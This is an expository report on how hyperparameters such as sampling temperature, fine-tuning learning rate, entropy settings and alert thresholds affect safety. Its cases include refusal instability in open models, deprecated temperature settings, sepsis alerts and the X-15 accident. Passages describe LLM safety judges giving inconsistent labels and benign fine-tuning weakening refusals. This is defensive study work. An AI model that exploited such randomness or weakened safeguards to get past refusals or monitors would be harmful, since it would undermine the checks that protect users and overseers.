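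## Language model experiments: sampling temperature and fine-tuning learning rate

An experimenter can send the same request to a frozen language model many times under different settings and compare the replies. This makes differences between settings easier to measure than in a cooling plant or a lending business, where such a comparison is rarely possible.

### How temperature changes the next word

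A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The examples here treat each token as a whole word. At each step, the model scores every word in its vocabulary. The software divides the scores by the temperature, converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, and randomly draws one word according to those probabilities. It adds the word to the text, and the model uses the extended text to score the next word.

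Suppose a user asks for the full lyrics of a recent song, and the reply can begin with only one of three words: "Sorry", with a score of 3, "Sure", with a score of 1, or "Well", with a score of 0.

| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

At temperature 0, the software skips the division and always picks the word with the highest score. This makes the model more consistent but not necessarily safer. If "Sure" had a score of 3 and "Sorry" a score of 1, the reply would begin with "Sure" every time at temperature 0 and with "Sorry" 11% of the time at temperature 1.

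If sampling picks a word other than the top-scoring one 1% of the time, 87% of 200-word replies contain at least one such word, and each one changes the scores of all the words after it.

Even at temperature 0, replies to the same prompt can vary slightly, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. The likely cause is rounding, because processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next and get slightly different totals. A tiny difference is enough to change which of two words with nearly equal scores is picked.

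### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how temperature affects refusals in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from two public collections. It answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, using a different random seed (a number that determines the sequence of random draws) each time. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

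The table shows the share of requests whose five replies at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. More than half of the increase comes between 0 and 0.3, so even a low temperature removes much of the consistency seen at temperature 0.

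However, the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen doesn't count this as better safety, because the models may have written less coherent replies that didn't engage with the request. An operator who tracked only average compliance would have preferred temperature 1, even though the models' decisions were least predictable there.

Many of the changes were between refusing and partially answering. Across all 20 replies to each request, 24.9% of requests got more than one label. This falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as unsafe, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. These rates also depend on the number of replies sampled per request. A request that gets an unusual label 5% of the time would show a change in 23% of five-reply tests but in 64% of 20-reply tests.

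Replies were least stable when it was least clear that the request was harmful. Of the 112 requests that mentioned copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. These categories are rough and come from keyword matching. Some requests may have been in two categories, because the counts for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to 132 unstable requests, while the highest total reported for any model is about 125.

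Part of the measured instability comes from the judge. When a second judge labeled the replies of two models, the two judges agreed on 89% of them. Keeping only the replies they agreed on cut the share of requests with changing labels from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this filter may also remove real changes. The original judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge's labels were still mixed for nine of those requests. A safety monitor built from a language model also has a temperature, which can make its alarms inconsistent.

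### Testing at one temperature and running at another

Many safety tests use a single reply to each request. For Llama, Larsen compared the label of one reply with the majority label of all five replies at the same temperature. The two labels agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The single reply is one of the five, so these figures are somewhat too high.

The majority label can also hide a risk, because a request that the model refuses three times and answers twice counts as refused. For safety, the model's compliance rate over all the times people make the request is more useful, but a few replies give only a rough estimate of it. If a model refuses a request five times in a row, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

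A test at temperature 0 may therefore not show how an application behaves at temperature 1. In the three-word example, the test would never record "Sure", but about one in nine of the application's replies would begin with it. Developers can't correct for this with a standard margin, because they don't know the direction of the difference in advance. In Larsen's experiment, full compliance was lower at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. It is safer to test at the temperature the application will use, with several replies to each request.

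Only the temperature and the seed changed in this experiment, so it isolates the effect of the setting better than most studies in earlier sections. But the requests and models stayed the same, so it can't show how an old temperature performs after a change. The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may be more consistent. They ran without the standing instructions that most applications add.

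### A new model under an old setting

Most applications call a model that another company runs. A developer chooses a temperature, writes it into the code, and may later switch models by changing only the model name. For the application, the new model is a changed environment, because the same request now leads to different replies.

As with rewards, the effect of a sampling temperature depends on the gaps between the model's token scores, so a temperature tuned for the old model may not suit the new one.

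Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* says that earlier models often benefited from tuning the temperature, but it strongly recommends the default of 1.0 for every Gemini 3 model because "Gemini 3's reasoning capabilities are optimized for the default setting". It warns that lower values "may lead to unexpected behavior, such as looping or degraded performance", particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. The guide gives no figures, so developers can't tell from it how much performance they would lose by keeping a temperature tuned for an earlier model.

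A plausible explanation for looping is that once a model has repeated a phrase, another repetition may become the most likely continuation, and only a random draw can break the pattern. Suppose the scores are 3, 1 and 0 again, and the top-scoring word continues the loop. The model leaves the loop after about six repetitions on average at temperature 1, after about 49 at 0.5, and never at 0. A developer who chose a low temperature to make an older model reliable could therefore make a newer one less reliable by keeping that setting.

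Several newer models no longer accept the setting. The table shows what happens to an application that still asks for a temperature of 0.2.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | The value takes effect, against Google's advice |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service ignores the value and returns a normal reply |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 | The request fails with an error |
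| GPT-6 models with reasoning switched on | Not supported; developers have to remove the value |

Google plans to return an error in future model generations when a request sets temperature, and the checklist in its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives no reason for dropping temperature. The setting is never available on two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, because they always reason. Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends guiding the model through its instructions instead. It also tells developers who used temperature 0 to get repeatable output that this "never guaranteed identical outputs".

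An error is inconvenient, but someone will notice it. A user of the code editor Cursor reported on its forum that Claude Opus 4.7 had stopped working through Amazon's Bedrock service (*Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*). Cursor confirmed in the thread that its software was still sending a temperature setting.

A service that ignores the temperature setting causes a silent failure if the application depended on it. The application keeps getting normal replies, but with a different amount of randomness than its developer tested. This can depend on which service the developer uses to reach the model. Anthropic returns an error when a developer sets a temperature for Claude Sonnet 5, but OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, ignores the value, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

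Software between the developer and the model can also drop a setting by mistake. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes how the company's toolkit for building AI agents treated a temperature of 0 as if the developer had set nothing, so Claude ran at its default, near 1.0. In Larsen's four models, the same difference in temperature raised the share of requests with inconsistent labels from 7.8% to 19.4%.

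Removing the temperature setting has mixed effects on safety. Developers can't carry an outdated temperature over to a model that rejects the setting. But Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical applications, which conflicts with Google's guidance for Gemini 3 and is impossible on Claude Opus 5. Developers can still measure consistency by repeating requests, but they have less control over it.

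Developers now do some of their tuning with reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, instead of temperature. As with temperature, a setting tuned for one model can stop working well on the next. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, Anthropic changed how much text each effort level allows, and it advises developers to test the levels again "rather than carrying over a setting tuned for an earlier model". OpenAI suggested a more limited check for the move to GPT-5.6, in which developers keep the current level as a baseline and compare it with the next one down.

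Switching models can also affect a developer who never chose an effort level. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the default as medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2. A request that omits the level still succeeds after the switch, and the change appears only in cost, speed and results.

Limits on reply length can also become outdated. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones, so an unchanged limit of 1,000 tokens may hold about a quarter less text. On Claude Fable 5.2, the model's reasoning also counts towards the limit and is harder to suppress than on the previous version, so a request with a low limit can end before the model writes any answer.

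### Learning rate and the loss of safety in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples for a particular job. It can weaken the model's refusals even if every example is harmless. Refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behavior, and ordinary fine-tuning scores the model only on the new examples, so it can favor a change that slightly improves those scores even if the change damages refusals.

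Researchers disagree about how much of this damage is avoidable. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) write that experiments have observed an inevitable loss of safety. They derive theoretical limits for two fine-tuning strategies designed to preserve safety and support them with numerical experiments. The limits depend on how similar the data are, how much their contexts overlap, and how quickly safety worsens as the weights change. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) instead attributes much of the damage to poor optimization settings, which would make it a tuning problem.

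A simple model shows how both could be partly right. Suppose that fine-tuning has to move the weights a distance D in a useful direction. Each update moves them α × g that way, where α is the learning rate and g is the average gradient. It also moves them a random distance of α × s in other directions, because each batch of examples is only a sample. The training then needs D/(αg) updates. The squares of the random movements add up, so the squared distance from the original weights ends up at about

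D² + α s² D / g.

The first term doesn't depend on the learning rate, while the second is proportional to it. With D = 1, g = 0.1 and s = 10, three learning rates give these results:

| Learning rate | Updates needed | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 1.1 |

If the loss of safety grows with the squared distance, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 removes most of that loss. Lowering the rate again helps much less, and no learning rate brings the loss of safety below 1. This remaining loss corresponds to the trade-off that Chen and colleagues consider fundamental, and any loss above it comes from a poorly chosen learning rate.

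The calculation assumes that the gradient stays constant and that movement in every direction is equally harmful, neither of which is true of a real network. It still suggests an experiment that could help settle the disagreement. Researchers could fine-tune one model at many learning rates, stop each run at the same score on the new task, and count unsafe replies. If the count at low rates fell to its level before fine-tuning, the damage would be avoidable. If it levelled off above that, lowering the learning rate alone would not be enough.

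In this model, ordinary tuning could also lead a developer to choose a harmful learning rate. All three rates make the same progress on the new job, but 0.01 needs only a hundredth as many updates as 0.0001. A developer who has a limited computing budget and measures only performance on the job would therefore choose 0.01, and would not notice the loss of safety without repeating the refusal tests after fine-tuning. A rate that was safe for one model and dataset might also be harmful for another, because D, g and s would all differ.

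Some methods add a safety score to the training objective, commonly with a fixed weight. This has the same weakness as the fixed penalties in constrained reinforcement learning, because the right weight depends on the task. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raises the further objection that an average can improve while some replies become much worse. If the safety loss (lower is better) falls by 0.1 on 990 test requests and rises by 5 on another ten, the average falls by about 0.05, although the model has become far less safe on 1% of requests.

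The method in *Beyond Average Safety* therefore limits the share of requests on which safety gets worse. In the paper's experiments, it improved performance on the new task and reduced safety on fewer requests than methods that used a weighted average or an ordinary constraint. A developer still has to choose the permitted share, but it is easier to understand than a weight and doesn't depend on the scale of the training score.

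### Randomness lost during reinforcement learning

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes answers to problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the words in correct answers more likely. During training, the model can lose much of its randomness. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this "entropy collapse" as probability concentrating on a limited set of words. As a result, the model explores fewer ways to solve a problem, much as an agent does when its exploration rate has fallen too low.

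The three-word example shows how this can happen. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the entropy at temperature 1 is 0.52. If training raises the score of the most likely word from 3 to 4, entropy falls to 0.27. If it instead raises the second word's score from 1 to 2, entropy rises to 0.71. The model samples its most likely words most often, so correct answers contain many of them, and rewarding those answers keeps reinforcing them.

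*UloRL* (2025) tested this explanation on three models. Entropy gradually fell in all three during ordinary training, but rose when the researchers left out words in correct answers that the model already predicted with high confidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also identifies words with positive advantages (those in answers that did better than usual) as the main cause of the fall. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also attributes the fall to the choice and order of training problems and to treating every word position alike.

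*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review that cites work by Cui and colleagues, concludes that a fixed entropy coefficient, the obvious remedy, is not enough to prevent collapse. One possible reason is that a fixed coefficient rewards randomness equally everywhere. Randomness may help where a solution could take several routes, but in the middle of a calculation it mostly causes errors. A coefficient large enough to preserve the useful randomness may add too much to the calculations.

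Developers also raise the sampling temperature to keep answers varied. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) lists this as a typical approach but criticizes earlier ways of controlling entropy, including one by Cui and colleagues, which it faults for penalizing some informative words too heavily. A fixed temperature also loses its effect as training goes on. If training doubled the gaps between the three scores, entropy at temperature 1 would fall from 0.52 to 0.11, and restoring it would require a temperature of 2. A temperature schedule that suited one model would fail on another whose scores spread apart at a different speed.

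*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that a more severe loss of randomness is associated with worse calibration, which makes alarms based on the model's confidence less reliable.

The only evidence on whether entropy settings carry over between models and tasks is indirect, and it suggests that they often won't. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that the relation between entropy and performance is "highly task-dependent", so the same level of entropy may accompany good results on one benchmark and poor results on another. A rule that adjusts the entropy coefficient to hold entropy at a target, as soft actor-critic does, would correct for differences in how quickly models lose randomness, but it would still need a suitable target for each task. A direct test would tune the coefficient or target on one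 model and task, apply it unchanged to others, and compare the results with separate tuning, as Patterson and colleagues did for reinforcement learning agents in small simulated environments.

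## Deployed systems: observations and case reports

Records of deployed systems rarely isolate the effect of a single hyperparameter. To judge a case, a reader needs to know which hyperparameter was fixed in advance, what changed in the environment, what happened afterward, and who noticed and how.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of Covid-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold. This threshold closely resembles an exploration rate, a temperature or a learning rate. People set it outside the model's training, usually after testing different values on data from past patients, and it continues to affect every decision after the model's weights are frozen.

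In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. The threshold stayed the same even though hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
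| Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the first row to the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The loss of low-risk patients explains only part of the higher share. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. Sicker patients most likely explain the other 410 alerts a day.

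Nurses at the University of Michigan were the first to notice the problem, and they complained of too many alerts. The university paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived. An automatic check on the total number of alerts might have reacted slowly, because two weeks after the first case the total was only 9% above its earlier level, although the share of patients with an alert had risen by more than 60%.

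This failure was not silent, and it may not have been a failure of the threshold. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and more alerts can mean either a worse model or more disease. Figures for a different sepsis model, from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), show why the number of alerts can't tell us which. At its chosen threshold, that model flagged 62% of hospital stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, so the model flagged about 14% of all stays and gave about six false alerts for every true one.

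Suppose the share of stays flagged rose to 20%. If this happened because sepsis had risen to 15% of stays, nearly half of the alerts would be correct. If sepsis had stayed at 3.3% and the model now flagged 18.6% of the stays without it, only one alert in ten would be correct. The number of alerts would be the same in both cases, but the first might call for more staff and the second for a higher threshold.

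Even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Wong and colleagues add that many hospitals designed their response to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, which may not suit patients with Covid-19. But pausing the alerts may also have harmed patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower where hospitals had introduced such systems. This association covers many different systems, so it can't show whether the pause in Michigan did harm. A higher threshold might have kept the most urgent alerts and removed many of the others, but Wong and colleagues report results for only one threshold.

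### Settings inside changing software

The hospitals' threshold became questionable because the patients changed. A threshold can also become invalid when the model behind it changes, as Sculley and colleagues warned in 2015 about a spam threshold. They based the warning on years of experience with live systems at Google. Their general principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", covers hyperparameters and sampling methods as well as input data.

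One of their examples begins with a badly calibrated input signal. A model trained on the signal learns to compensate for the error. When another team corrects the signal, the model's predictions can suddenly get worse. A threshold tuned on the old predictions could then be wrong too, even though nobody changed the threshold or the model.

Sculley and colleagues also describe why engineers overlook such constants. In a mature system, the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code, yet engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought and may not test it. Programs also tend to store constants as bare numbers, with no label to show whether a number is a decision threshold or a multiplier. Years later, an engineer who finds a 0.5 in the code may not know what it does or which data it was chosen for.

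This is testimony from experienced engineers, who don't report how often settings fail. The most dramatic loss they cite is that of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code rather than a failed setting.

The recent temperature problems in Agno's toolkit and the code editor Cursor were faults in passing the setting to a model. Neither is an example of a value that worked well and later became a bad choice.

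### A self-adjusting controller in the X-15

The 1967 loss of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, is evidence against assuming that a system is safe from outdated constants because it adjusts its own settings.

The setting in this case was the gain, which determined how far the X-15's controller moved the tail surfaces for a given rate of unwanted rotation. In thin air these surfaces have little effect, so the controller needs a high gain. In dense air the same gain makes it overcorrect and oscillate. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot could select from fixed gains. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until a slight oscillation appeared, then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a preset level.

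The MH-96 met all its specifications in acceptance tests. Over 65 flights it had only two persistent failures, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights above the atmosphere. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft manageable after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not have flown without it.

Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes three fixed constants in the MH-96 that mattered on the last flight. The first was the reference level for the oscillation. The second was a pair of gain levels controlling the small rockets that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for the tail to work. The rockets switched on when the average gain reached the 90% level and off when it fell to the 60% level. Engineers had chosen both levels from flight experience. The third was a limit on the rate of yaw, or sideways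 turning. Above 20 degrees per second, a circuit treated the reading as a sensor failure and disconnected the sensor.

On November 15, 1967, one minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc, spreading electrical noise through the aircraft for almost three minutes. The MH-96 couldn't distinguish this noise from the oscillation it was designed to measure, so it repeatedly lowered the gain. The aircraft handled acceptably at minimum gain at lower altitudes, but above the atmosphere the low gain kept the steering rockets off most of the time.

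No instrument showed the pilot, Major Michael Adams, that the rockets were off. Each time he began a scheduled maneuver, the rockets happened to have just switched back on, so the aircraft responded. He later changed to a separate manual control, apparently misread his display, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. It entered a spin, and about ten seconds later the yaw circuit disconnected a working sensor because the aircraft was turning faster than 20 degrees per second.

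The gain then went from too low to too high. Adams's large control movements and the rapid rotation masked the slight oscillation, so the MH-96 raised its gains to the maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into denser air, but the gain for pitch, the up-and-down motion of the nose, stayed too high. The tail surfaces swung back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet, and Adams died.

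People on the ground had noticed several symptoms. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that the aircraft's data became erratic as soon as the arcing began, and that a member of ground control said the pilot was having a control problem. Adams reported malfunction lights and the loss of two dampers. Yet 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller told him that he was in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when these signs appeared.

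The accident had many causes. Barshi and colleagues attribute its start to the untested experimental equipment and the final breakup to the oscillations that the MH-96 produced. They judge that Adams would probably have prevented those oscillations by disengaging the MH-96 when he changed to manual control. The sepsis study lacks this kind of comparison, although this one rests on a reconstruction of the flight. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also point to instrument failures and the design of the pilot's displays. Thompson and Welsh note that faster actuators or separate tail surfaces for pitch and roll would also have prevented the final loss of control. They don't blame the adaptive feature alone, but they don't clear it of blame either, because in theory it should have worked despite such practical limitations.

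Engineers had seen a version of the rocket problem before the aircraft's first flight with the MH-96. In the ground simulator, the pilot's sharp control movements could push the gain low enough to switch off the rockets. The engineers added a filter to reduce the effect of those movements and changed the switching rule to tolerate brief dips in gain. These changes suited that disturbance, but the electrical noise lasted much longer and came from another source. Like the adaptive rules for exploration and learning rates, the MH-96 relied on an indirect signal that other events could distort.

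Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident is too few to show that adaptive controllers fail more often than fixed ones. Thompson and Welsh advised designers to use an adaptive controller only if it had distinct advantages over a simpler system, such as switching among several fixed gains. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* instead describes a newer adaptive controller that uses scheduled gains and allows for actuators that have reached their limits.

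### Whether deployed agents should keep learning

The X-15 controller adjusted a few gains by a fixed rule. A learning agent can change its whole policy, so it can adapt in more ways but is harder to test. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue that developers should accept this difficulty whenever an agent can't learn an ideal policy before release but still receives a trustworthy reward afterwards. They expect the world to keep changing as equipment wears out, people's goals change, new situations arise, and the agent's own actions alter its environment. A frozen policy then gets worse until someone retrains it.

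One commercial example is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions to the current model, train on them and release an update. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures use the same baseline, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and users benefited by seeing fewer unwanted ones.

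In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced an algorithm that matches drivers with passengers and learns from the results as they arrive. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches available next. Before the full release, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in the live system and compare the results. Lyft reported more than $30 million a year in additional revenue and shorter waits for passengers.

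These examples show that companies can run learning agents profitably at large scale. They are weaker evidence that continued learning caused the gains, because the new systems may also have been better designed or trained on better data. A direct test would freeze one copy of the new system, let another keep learning, and compare them over several months. Behdin and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a small simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint. The frozen policy failed as friction increased, while the learning agent maintained its performance.

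A frozen policy is easier to certify. Testers can examine it at length, list its failures and set limits on its use, knowing that the policy they tested is the one that will run. Once an agent updates its weights, those results describe an earlier version. At Cursor's pace, a 24-hour safety review would be about 12 to 16 versions out of date when it finished. This may be acceptable for code suggestions, which a programmer can reject, but much less so for an agent that sets insulin doses.

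Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't a safe alternative because it either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This is a convincing argument against assuming that one round of testing is enough forever, but it doesn't show that an agent that keeps learning is safer. Learning can also go wrong, as it did when Mesbahi and colleagues' agents collapsed during long runs. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can switch to. They also want researchers to treat hyperparameter tuning as part of deployment instead of finishing it in advance.

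Developers can also revise the system between deployments. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which an agent learns while it runs, people analyze its records, and a revised algorithm goes into the next deployment. They accept that frozen policies can work well when an accurate simulator exists and little changes, as in the racing game Gran Turismo. They focus mainly on systems that interact with people, such as apps that send health prompts. Poorly chosen prompts can make a user delete the app, which limits how much an agent can explore.

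Behdin and colleagues say that retraining that depends on human judgment limits when and how an agent can improve, whereas Gazi and colleagues consider human oversight critical. For hyperparameters, human review has a clear advantage because developers can regularly compare the old exploration rate or learning rate with alternatives. It works only if the world changes slowly relative to the time between reviews.

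### Why documented cases are scarce

Outsiders usually can't see the settings of a commercial system. Behdin and colleagues report revenue, request counts and update times for their two commercial examples, but no exploration rate or learning rate. Without the original values, outsiders can't tell whether those settings stopped suiting the conditions.

Even investigators with full access may struggle to isolate a cause. NASA had flight recordings, radio transcripts and a simulator of the X-15, yet in 2014, 47 years after the accident, Dennehy and colleagues were still trying to resolve questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed. Few companies would investigate a 1% fall in revenue as thoroughly. An engineer who suspects an old learning rate is more likely to change it along with several other things and not investigate further, so no one can tell from the record which change helped.

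Reported cases are also unlikely to be typical. Nurses complained because the sepsis model produced too many alerts. If the patient population had changed so that scores fell, the same threshold would have produced too few alerts, and nurses would have had less reason to complain. Someone would have had to look for missed cases of sepsis to find that failure.

Switchback experiments like Lyft's could provide better evidence. A company could alternate between its old exploration rate and a new one, keep everything else the same, and compare rewards and safety violations. The method works less well for learning rates, because the effects of each rate persist in the agent's weights after the switch. Using two separate copies of the agent would avoid that problem, as long as neither copy's actions changed the other's environment.

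## Should robustness to hyperparameters be reported as a safety property?

If developers published their systems' hyperparameters, outsiders could more easily investigate failures like those in the previous section. But the values alone don't show how close each one is to a value that would cause harm. Developers would also have to report how the system behaves at other values, and whether the released values stay safe when conditions change. Research conferences already ask for part of this information. EU law may require some of it too, although the two provisions that come closest don't mention hyperparameters.

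### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper, according to its handbook (2026). The handbook's code of ethics lists hyperparameters, code and weights as information that outsiders need to audit a system. In the checklist, NeurIPS asks whether the authors specified their hyperparameters and how they chose them. Authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason. NeurIPS also asks whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. A reader may therefore learn that failed runs used extra computing, but not how badly the settings in those runs performed.

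ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for conferences on language processing, asks authors to report the results of their hyperparameter searches, including searches that they stopped early or that didn't produce the best result. This lets readers judge which hyperparameters were important to tune. ACL Rolling Review also asks authors to name their tuning dataset, which should not normally be the one used for the final evaluation.

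*Reproducibility*, from the general artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, includes an optional checklist that covers the number and range of values authors tried for each hyperparameter. A paper can earn the grade "credible" by listing its final values, and needs the ranges only for the higher grade, "convincing".

| Information about hyperparameters | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | IJCAI |
|---|---|---|---|
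| Final or best values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the authors chose them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Range of values tried | No | Not specifically | Yes |
| Results at other values | No | Yes | No |
| Results after the environment changes | No | No | No |

These checklists mainly help other researchers repeat an experiment, and the final values are often enough for that. An operator needs more than the final values, because the conditions of the experiment will not last. The checklists also apply to papers, not products. For example, Google gave its temperature advice for Gemini 3 without figures.

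### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. After a postponement in 2026, these duties begin on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including faults in their environment. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. An exploration rate can affect this risk, because an agent that has stopped trying an action collects data only on the others. The article doesn't mention hyperparameters, but it requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring robustness, which could include tests of hyperparameters.

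The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that developers of high-risk systems must prepare. This documentation includes the main design choices, any planned changes, the metrics used to measure robustness, signed test reports and a plan for monitoring the system after release. Developers must also describe what the system optimizes and "the relevance of the different parameters".

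"Parameters" could mean hyperparameters, learned weights or input variables. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, advises developers in a non-binding guide to describe the importance of every parameter. Its example is an insulin pump whose "parameters" are blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar, all inputs. The Act's annex on general-purpose models, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, repeats the phrase from *Annex IV* but also lists the "number of parameters", which normally means weights. A developer who followed the insulin example could describe every input without mentioning a learning rate or a decision threshold.

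Other parts of the Spanish guide are more relevant to tuning. AESIA advises developers to list their experiments and explain how the results affected the choice of model. In one example, the developer of a system that grants financial aid accepts slightly more false positives so that fewer eligible families miss out, and documents the decision. Developers often make this kind of trade-off by adjusting a threshold. Mondaq's legal summary, *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance*, describes a companion guide on accuracy that mentions reporting hyperparameters as a way to avoid overfitting. Overfitting means fitting a system so closely to its development data that it does worse on new cases. Checking for it doesn't show how well the system would work after the world changes.

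Developers must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after release. If it included the original settings, investigators would have a starting point they usually lack today, though the public might not see the documentation.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). It notes that the planned EU standards don't yet give this level of detail, and proposes standards that take account of the use case, the data and the model. A useful report on hyperparameters would need the same detail. For example, someone could check the claim that "fewer than 1% of runs break the pressure limit at exploration rates up to 0.03, even when demand is 30% higher", whereas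 "robust to its exploration rate" is too vague to check.

### What a single score leaves out

Two systems with the same score can have very different margins for error in their hyperparameters. In tests by Töpperwien and colleagues, the method GCIVL had almost the same best success rate in the medium maze (0.74) as on the robot-arm task Scene (0.73), but 3% of its hyperparameter settings were near-best in the maze, compared with 41% on Scene.

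These shares exaggerate the difference somewhat. The average success rate over all 64 settings was 0.49 in the maze and 0.55 on Scene, so replacing the best setting with a random one would lower the success rate on average by 0.25 in the maze and 0.18 on Scene. A report should therefore include the average as well as the share of near-best settings.

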